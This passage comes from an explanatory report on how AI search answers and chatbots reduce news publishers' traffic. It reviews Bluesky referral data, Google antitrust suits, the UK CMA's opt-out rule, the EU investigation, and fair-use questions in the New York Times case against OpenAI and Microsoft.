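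These publishers were comparing Bluesky with networks that send them very few readers. Threads consistently supplied less than 0.1% of publishers' referral traffic in the 18 months to mid-2025, while Facebook supplied 2% to 3%, according to Chartbeat data in Engadget's *Threads users still barely click links*. Similarweb estimated in late 2024 that *The Boston Globe* received 53,400 visits from Bluesky and 7,900 from Threads, or nearly seven times as many from Bluesky. If that ratio held for every publisher, Bluesky would have supplied less than 0.7% of referral traffic. The newspaper itself put the ratio at three to one, which would lower the share to less than 0.3%.

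Bluesky's audience has shrunk since then. Its mobile app averaged 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb figures quoted in Lagidze's *Bluesky lost half its active users* (2026). The figures exclude people who use the website or other apps on the protocol. About 3 million people opened the app each day in July, a quarter fewer than a year earlier (The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026)). Comscore, which counts US visitors, found that Bluesky's audience fell 44% between June 2025 and March 2026, while X's held steady at about 133 million, according to EMARKETER's *X is outlasting its would-be replacements*.

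Current figures for visits to news sites are scarce. The software author Martin Fowler published data for his own website, which had 1.7 million visits in the 90 days to 7 September 2026. Google sent about 300,000 of them. LinkedIn sent far fewer, X fewer still, and Bluesky a small fraction of X's number (Fowler (2026), in *Social Media Engagement*). His readers are mostly programmers, so the social networks could rank differently for a newspaper, but the gap between Google and Bluesky is so wide that it would probably remain.

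People on Bluesky share news, but on a modest scale. On one day in November 2026, about 1,400 accounts shared links to *The Guardian*, the most widely shared news site on the network, and about 1,000 shared links to *The New York Times*, according to bskycheck's *Most shared news sites on Bluesky today*. These counts are a poor guide to visits, because one shared link can bring many readers or none.

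### Why AI companies can copy open posts

bskycheck can count links across the whole network because the firehose is public. An AI company can use the same stream to collect posts for training or for answers, without asking Bluesky or the people who wrote them. Graber and colleagues invited researchers to use the network as a dataset, and the protocol gives everyone else the same access. In November 2024 an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a collection of one million Bluesky posts, then withdrew it after users objected.

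A closed network can refuse such access or charge for it. X has even shut out Nitter and Xcancel, which let people read its posts without visiting X. Closing the network gives X, but not the people who wrote the posts, control over a valuable source of AI data. Because Bluesky's network is open, the company can't sell exclusive access to its users' posts, and users can't easily prevent anyone from taking them.

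Bluesky has said it doesn't train generative AI on users' posts, but that promise binds only Bluesky. In March 2025 it proposed a way for users to state whether others may use their posts for generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives or connections to other networks. Software that reads the posts could then find each user's choice in the account's data, but the choice would only be a request, like robots.txt, which operators could ignore.

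Newspapers lose little by posting only headlines and links. They would risk more by publishing whole articles through the protocol, which Bluesky is encouraging through its work with Standard.site, a system for longer writing. If the full text were in the public stream, an AI company could copy it without sending a crawler to the newspaper's website, so Cloudflare would have no request to block or charge for. A newspaper that wants to sell licences should therefore post a summary and keep the article on its own site.

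### Followers and people who search

An open network is most useful for readers who already know a publisher. A parent who follows the local newspaper on Bluesky can learn about the school closure without searching for it, and no AI answer comes between the headline and the link. Such readers may also be valuable even if there are few of them. *The Boston Globe* reported 4.5 times higher conversions to paid subscriptions from Bluesky than from Threads.

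A publisher would still need many followers. Suppose the newspaper used to get 100,000 visits a month from Google and lost 16% of them to AI Overviews, the average loss implied by Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If each Bluesky follower clicked on one link a month, the newspaper would need 16,000 followers to replace those visits. A national newspaper could manage that, but a local one would struggle to find so many in its own area because the app has only about 10 million monthly users worldwide.

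Sites that answer practical questions have even less to gain from open protocols. Someone who wants to descale a kettle has no reason to already follow a kettle website, and won't need it again for months. Search used to bring such sites a steady supply of new visitors, and a protocol that preserves existing connections can't replace them.

The AT Protocol also doesn't affect what Google does with its copy of a page. If the parent asks Google about the school, Google can still draw its answer from the newspaper's report, no matter how many followers the newspaper has or where it keeps its account.

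## What competition and copyright law can require

Even a newspaper with many loyal readers can't control what Google does with its copy of an article. Publishers have asked regulators and courts for that control under competition law, which restricts how a dominant company may treat the businesses that depend on it, and copyright law, which restricts what anyone may copy. In Britain, competition law has given publishers a right to keep their work out of Google's AI answers, but no right to payment. Copyright could bring some publishers a lot of money, but much of the dispute is about how companies trained their models, which is only indirectly related to lost visits.

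### The complaint that Google ties search to AI answers

A company ties two products when it refuses to supply one that customers need unless they also accept the other. Publishers say Google did something similar. Until the new setting became available this summer, a newspaper could not keep its pages out of AI answers without damaging its ordinary search listings.

Penske Media made this complaint when it sued Google in the United States in 2025. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* lists claims of coercive reciprocal dealing, tying and monopoly maintenance. Reciprocal dealing, in which each side supplies something to the other, becomes coercive when one side is too powerful to refuse. Penske argued that Google used its search monopoly to demand more content for the same traffic. In the tying claim, Penske treated search and AI answers as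 two products, and in the third claim it accused Google of unlawfully protecting its monopoly.

Google replied that AI Overviews were a lawful improvement to its search engine and that there was no coercion, tying or harm to competition (The Fashion Law, *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit*, 2026). It also called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms (Varona, *Google Moves To Toss Penske Media's AI Overview Suit*, 2026). American law generally lets even very large companies choose their trading partners.

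Google's point about product improvement is serious because search engines have added maps, weather forecasts and snippets for years, and a court that treated each addition as a separate product would end up supervising the design of the page. But Google now lets websites opt out of AI answers and stay in ordinary search, so it can evidently separate the two uses of an article.

### Penske's lawsuit in the United States

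The case went to Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, who had ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. On 30 September 2026 he nevertheless dismissed Penske's suit and a similar one from the education company Chegg. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him as writing that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate".

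Mehta ruled before any trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. He decided that the conduct the publishers described would not break competition law even if they could prove it, but he didn't reject their account of their lost traffic.

The reciprocal dealing claim failed because Chegg and Penske Media had described only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement". 久遠 (2026) reported in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* that the companies also failed to show that search and AI Overviews were separate products, which a tying claim requires, and that they defined the market for another monopoly claim too vaguely. Mehta did not consider their claims under state law.

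A future plaintiff could define the market more carefully, but would struggle to point to an agreement, because the "social contract" that Lanzone described was only a custom. Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying, but that antitrust law can't replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause.

He had already dismissed in March a case brought by two small newspaper publishers from Arkansas and Mississippi. They lacked standing, meaning the right to sue over that harm, and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

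A company that wins an antitrust case in the United States can normally recover three times its losses, but Penske has obtained nothing so far. It can appeal, although no appeal appears to have become public. The earlier finding that Google is a monopolist is under appeal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. If the monopoly finding were overturned, publishers would have to prove Google's power over search again in any new case.

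### The UK's rules for Google

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) got further because it didn't have to prove that Google had broken the law. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company's future conduct. Under the UK's 2024 digital markets law, those rules can include a ban on making businesses use one service alongside another. The CMA could therefore address the link between search and AI answers without showing, as Penske had to, that the link was illegal tying.

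The CMA imposed its first such rule on 3 June 2026. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google has three main duties:

- **Control.** Publishers must be able to withhold their pages from AI answers and from the training of Google's AI models, inside and outside search. They must be able to keep individual pages or sections out of the answers in search. Google may not lower a site's ranking because it opts out.
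- **Information.** Google must explain how it uses publishers' content and tell them how often its AI features show their links and how often people click.
- **Attribution.** Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach the source.

Google objected that letting publishers control individual pages would require it to crawl websites constantly. The CMA saw no evidence that page controls would require more crawling. Google also objected to "free-riding", saying publishers could keep the traffic from AI answers while refusing to contribute to the training behind them. This objection seems weak, because a newspaper that allows grounding supplies the article the answer needs and gets few clicks in return.

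The rule leaves several gaps. Google doesn't have to remove articles from models already trained on them, and it may still use articles it finds in open-source datasets, though it may not get around an opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site. The CMA also rejected requests for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher has to accept both or opt out of both. The CMA said that too many options could make the choice harder.

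Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so they could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA considered this comparably effective but less proportionate. Google would still have to keep the two sets of copies apart in its own systems, so the CMA would have to check Google's internal processes either way.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to introduce the page control, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google made its sitewide setting available worldwide in August and began reporting clicks from AI features on 1 December. The CMA does not appear to have said yet whether these changes are sufficient. Google must send the CMA compliance reports every six months during the first year.

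British publishers can now demand control and information from Google, but not a fee. The CMA has promised to "bring forward work on further measures" if the rule doesn't lead to a fair exchange of value. The rule covers only searches made in the UK, though it bars Google from punishing a publisher elsewhere for opting out in the UK. American newspapers can use the same setting because Google chose to offer it everywhere, so Google could withdraw it in the United States without breaking the UK's rule.

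### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. The Commission could order changes or fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. A fine would go into the EU's budget, so publishers would benefit only if Google changed its behavior.

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission asked whether they planned to use the setting and what would persuade them to. The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. If few publishers opt out, the Commission will have to interpret their answers carefully, because some may value the clicks from AI answers while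 others may regard the setting as useless or fear losing visibility.

Five French publishing and online-business associations added a complaint on 29 October. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports their argument that publishers depend on Google to reach readers while Google uses their work in features likely to replace visits. Their public statement has no traffic figures, but they plan to give the Commission evidence gathered since AI Overviews and AI Mode launched in France on 22 July 2026. French publishers can compare their traffic immediately before and after the launch, which could be informative if they account for the usual summer fall in traffic.

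In August, a French press association urged France's national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a requirement would go further than the UK's rule, which leaves payment to negotiation.

The European Commission has shown it is willing to regulate Google's results page. In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), it found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, including those for shopping and flights, more favorably than others. The decision does not settle the complaint about AI answers, but Agarwal and Sen suggest that AI Overviews may raise a similar concern because Google puts its own answer above the websites that supplied the information.

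| | What publishers could gain | What they had obtained by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Control over AI use, click data, clear attribution; perhaps payment terms later | A legal right to the first three, with page controls due by March 2027 |
| EU | Binding changes to Google's conduct | An investigation, but apparently no formal charges |
| US | Damages and a court order | Nothing; Penske can appeal |

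### What happens when one newspaper opts out

Agarwal and Sen argue that an opt-out leaves the main problem unsolved, because people click less when they see an AI answer, whoever supplied it.

The clicks in their experiment can be used to estimate the value of an opt-out. Suppose the local newspaper is the first ordinary result for 1,000 searches with an AI Overview at the top. Its listing would get about 120 clicks. If overviews attract three citation clicks per 100 searches and eight sources share them equally, the newspaper would get about four more clicks from being cited.

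| Newspaper's choice | What happens to the overview | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part | Appears and cites the newspaper | 124 |
| Opts out | Appears with other sources | 120 |
| Opts out | Disappears | 230 |

The newspaper loses almost nothing by opting out, but it usually gains nothing either. It benefits overall if opting out removes the overview from more than about 3% of these searches. An exclusive investigation might easily exceed that threshold, since Google may have no other source for it, but a report on a football match almost certainly would not.

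Some publishers would lose more by opting out. The site that attributed 21% of its clicks to Google's AI features would have about 32 AI clicks for every 120 from ordinary listings. Opting out would not increase its traffic unless the overview disappeared for nearly 30% of searches.

The example also assumes that ordinary rankings stay the same. Agarwal and Sen warn that appearing in AI answers could improve a site's ranking, for instance if the two reinforce each other over time. The UK's rule prevents Google from penalising a site for opting out, but it may not protect a newspaper that becomes less prominent because fewer people see its name.

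### Opt-outs as bargaining power

The CMA accepts that an opt-out may not bring readers back by itself, but argues that publishers will be able to negotiate better because they can now keep their work out of Google's AI features without leaving its search results. In the example above, the newspaper would lose four clicks by using the new setting, compared with all 124 by blocking Googlebot, so Google has much more reason to believe a threat to opt out.

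Controls over individual pages should strengthen that threat. The newspaper could withhold its investigations, which Google can't easily replace, and leave its football reports in AI answers. Publishers told the CMA that this would help them negotiate suitable terms. *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, similarly says the rule should "give publishers back some leverage".

A credible threat to withdraw gives a publisher little leverage, though, if Google can easily do without its pages. Suppose any one of several pages could answer a question, and each publisher decides independently whether to withdraw. The table shows how often all of them would withdraw.

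| Pages that could supply the answer | Half of publishers opt out | 90% of publishers opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% |

When eight pages contain the answer to a question, Google would lose almost none of these answers if half of all publishers left, and fewer than half if 90% did. Many of the remaining sources also have no reason to leave. A school, for example, wants parents to know its closing date and doesn't lose advertising income when Google tells them.

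Publishers could increase their power by acting together, but an agreement among competitors to boycott Google could break competition law. They would probably need a structure that regulators accept, perhaps one like the collective licences used in music.

In a response to the CMA, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen pointed out that EU copyright law already lets publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined this right. They said Britain should make licensing mandatory. Other respondents, including *Daily Mail* publisher DMG Media, asked the CMA to move faster on payment terms.

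The CMA plans to monitor new deals between Google and publishers as one sign of whether the opt-out works. Google already pays about 100 publishers, which suggests that it sees some value in their cooperation.

The UK's opt-out rule does not bind Google's competitors, such as OpenAI, so a parent can ask ChatGPT about the school instead. The International Centre for Law and Economics told the CMA that it risked creating two sets of obligations, because Google would need permission for uses that other AI companies could attempt under ordinary copyright law. Copyright law therefore matters more to publishers that want a rule covering every AI company.

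### Fair use and market harm

In the United States, a company may sometimes copy protected work without permission under a doctrine called fair use. A judge considers four factors:

1. **Purpose.** Did the company use the work for something new, and was the use commercial?
2. **Nature of the work.** Copyright generally protects factual reporting less strongly than fiction.
3. **Amount.** How much of the work did the company take, and how important was that part?
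4. **Market harm.** How does the use affect the market for the original, or its value?

The judge weighs the factors together, so a publisher that proves some market harm doesn't automatically win. The fourth factor matters most to Lanzone's argument because it concerns whether people use the copy in place of the original. If a chatbot reproduced most of a paid article, a reader might cancel a subscription or never buy one, which would be straightforward substitution. The judge would also consider the effect if many companies did the same thing.

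Lost licence fees can count as market harm too. The argument risks becoming circular, because a publisher could say that it lost a fee whenever anyone copied its work without paying. Courts therefore look for a market that already exists or is likely to develop. Rijo reported that David Buttle of the publishers' coalition SPUR argues that the deals signed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others are evidence of such a market. Those companies could reply that they signed some deals for convenience or protection from lawsuits, and that such deals do not prove that the law requires a licence.

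A third kind of harm is more disputed. An AI model trained on novels could produce thousands of competing ones without copying any passages. Publishers and authors say this can dilute the market for the originals. An AI company can answer that copyright has never protected writers from competition by people who learned from their books.

Some financial losses don't count as harm under copyright law. A damaging review may persuade everyone to avoid a film, but that loss doesn't count because the review doesn't replace the film. Copyright also doesn't protect facts. If a newspaper reports that a school will close in July and a rival repeats the news in its own words, the first newspaper may lose readers without having a copyright claim. Publishers have to show that the harm comes from the use of their protected work, which includes the wording and the selection of material, and not just from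 the spread of information.

### Claims about training and claims about answers

AI companies copy articles at different stages, and the connection with lost visits is closer at some stages than at others.

| Claim | What the company copies | Connection with lost visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Large collections of articles, before users ask anything | Indirect: the articles may help build a product that replaces news sites |
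| Grounding | Current articles that help answer a question | Direct if the user would otherwise have opened them |
| Output | Protected wording or other expression that appears in an answer | Direct, but the answer has to use more than the article's facts |

Training on a newspaper's articles can harm the newspaper even if the model never retrieves anything from its website again. But it is hard to tell how many visits the newspaper lost because the model was trained on its articles, since the model also learned from many other pages and people use it for much besides news. A ruling on training could also leave undecided whether AI companies may copy current articles for grounding, which means giving them to the model as sources for its answers.

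Grounding claims fit Lanzone's complaint better. When Google or ChatGPT reads the newspaper's report to find the closing date, it may copy the full text internally even if the answer contains only the date. The publisher can object to that copy, but the company can reply that the reader skipped the report because the answer gave the date, a fact anyone may repeat. Courts will have to decide whether the lost visit is market harm from copying or ordinary competition in supplying facts. Wikimedia's request for a ruling on pages fetched by ChatGPT raises a closely related question.

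Agarwal and Sen say their experiment could help courts assess substitution, but it can't establish whether the answers were too similar to protected articles or whether the use was fair. The lost clicks they measured combine the effects of facts and wording. A more useful experiment for a copyright case would compare answers that give only the facts with answers that also use the articles' distinctive explanations or phrasing. If both reduced visits equally, the publisher would have a harder time blaming the use of its protected expression for the lost visits.

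Earlier cases about training have had different outcomes. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic had not broken the law by training Claude on copyrighted books, according to CJR (2025). Two days later, another judge rejected authors' case against Meta because he considered their arguments invalid. In 2026, however, a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing product, Abu-Fadel reported.

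The Ross case shows that training isn't always fair use. A newspaper has a better argument when an AI company uses its articles to compete for news readers than when the company uses them to build, say, a programming assistant. Ross sold a legal research tool to the same kind of customer as Westlaw, whereas ChatGPT has many uses besides replacing a newspaper. The appeals court's decision also doesn't bind judges in New York, where the largest publishers' case is taking place.

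### *The New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft

*The New York Times*, eight Daily News titles, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when no important facts are in dispute and the law clearly favors one side.

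The publishers filed their answering papers the same day with much of the evidence blacked out, then filed a version with most of it visible on 17 September. Their brief covers both training and answers. The publishers allege that the companies made about 3.9 million copies of 945,000 works from the *Times*, and 7.4 million copies of 1.4 million works from the Daily News group.

These large numbers support the claims about training, but they are little evidence of substitution. A company could copy an article five times while preparing training data without the publisher losing a single reader. Microsoft's click-through rates for Bing Chat are more relevant to the claims about answers, although they don't show what the same users would have clicked on without a chatbot.

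The brief also reports that 36% of *Times* subscribers who use ChatGPT for news said they no longer needed news from the *Times*. They were still subscribed, so they may have meant to cancel or been paying for something else, such as games or recipes. Comparing cancellation rates among similar subscribers who do and don't use ChatGPT would provide stronger evidence of market harm.

Nick Turley's internal message is stronger evidence on the same point. He described an "existential threat" to publishers and wrote that the products were "largely substitutive" and would become more so as they improved (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Publishers argue that this shows OpenAI and Microsoft knew they were competing with the journalism they had used. Rijo reported that Alan Chapell, a privacy specialist, thinks such an admission probably destroys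 the fair use defence.

Chapell may be too confident. Turley made a striking statement about what the product does to its competitors, but a new newspaper can also replace an old one without copying it. Stein would still have to consider how much of the effect comes from copying protected work, along with the other three factors.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots had "substituted" visits by giving people information without their "needing to go to the underlying source", according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. He also said that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it. That second statement helps the *Times*, which charges readers, more than it helps a free recipe site. It is an opinion about how companies should behave, and the judge doesn't have to treat it as the legal rule.

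Other statements are more dramatic but less useful as evidence of lost visits. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the alleged copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", Katz reported. He believed that a fair use victory would make a mockery of the idea of fair use. His view matters because he worked for one of the defendants, but he wasn't deciding a legal question or measuring what readers did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that its models were "excellent at news". That helps publishers argue that news was valuable in training, though a model can be good at a task for reasons other than copying one newspaper.

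OpenAI has maintained since early in the case that training on publicly available web pages is fair use, and has described word-for-word repetition of articles as a rare fault it was trying to eliminate. If Stein accepts both points, publishers could lose much of their case over training but still have a claim over articles that ChatGPT fetches to answer questions. If he finds important facts still in dispute, he could leave them for a trial.

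### What a copyright victory would bring publishers

If the defendants lose on training, they could owe very large damages. American law normally allows at least $750 in damages for each eligible work, without proof of the exact loss. If all 945,000 *Times* works qualified separately, the minimum would be about $709 million, nearly three times the reported value of News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI. The actual total could be much lower, because some works may not qualify and a court may treat a whole newspaper issue as one work.

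Small publishers would find it harder to get such a payment because they have less money for lawyers, and those that haven't registered their articles in time can't claim these fixed damages. They could still benefit if a ruling persuaded AI companies to buy licences. Danielle Coffey, who leads the News/Media Alliance, expects a decision requiring payment to push publishers toward negotiating collectively, Rijo reported.

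A ruling that AI companies need a licence to use current articles in answers would probably be worth more to the local newspaper than one about old training data. The newspaper could then charge for this morning's report on the school or refuse to supply it. But it couldn't claim ownership of the closing date, and an AI company could still take that from the school's own website.
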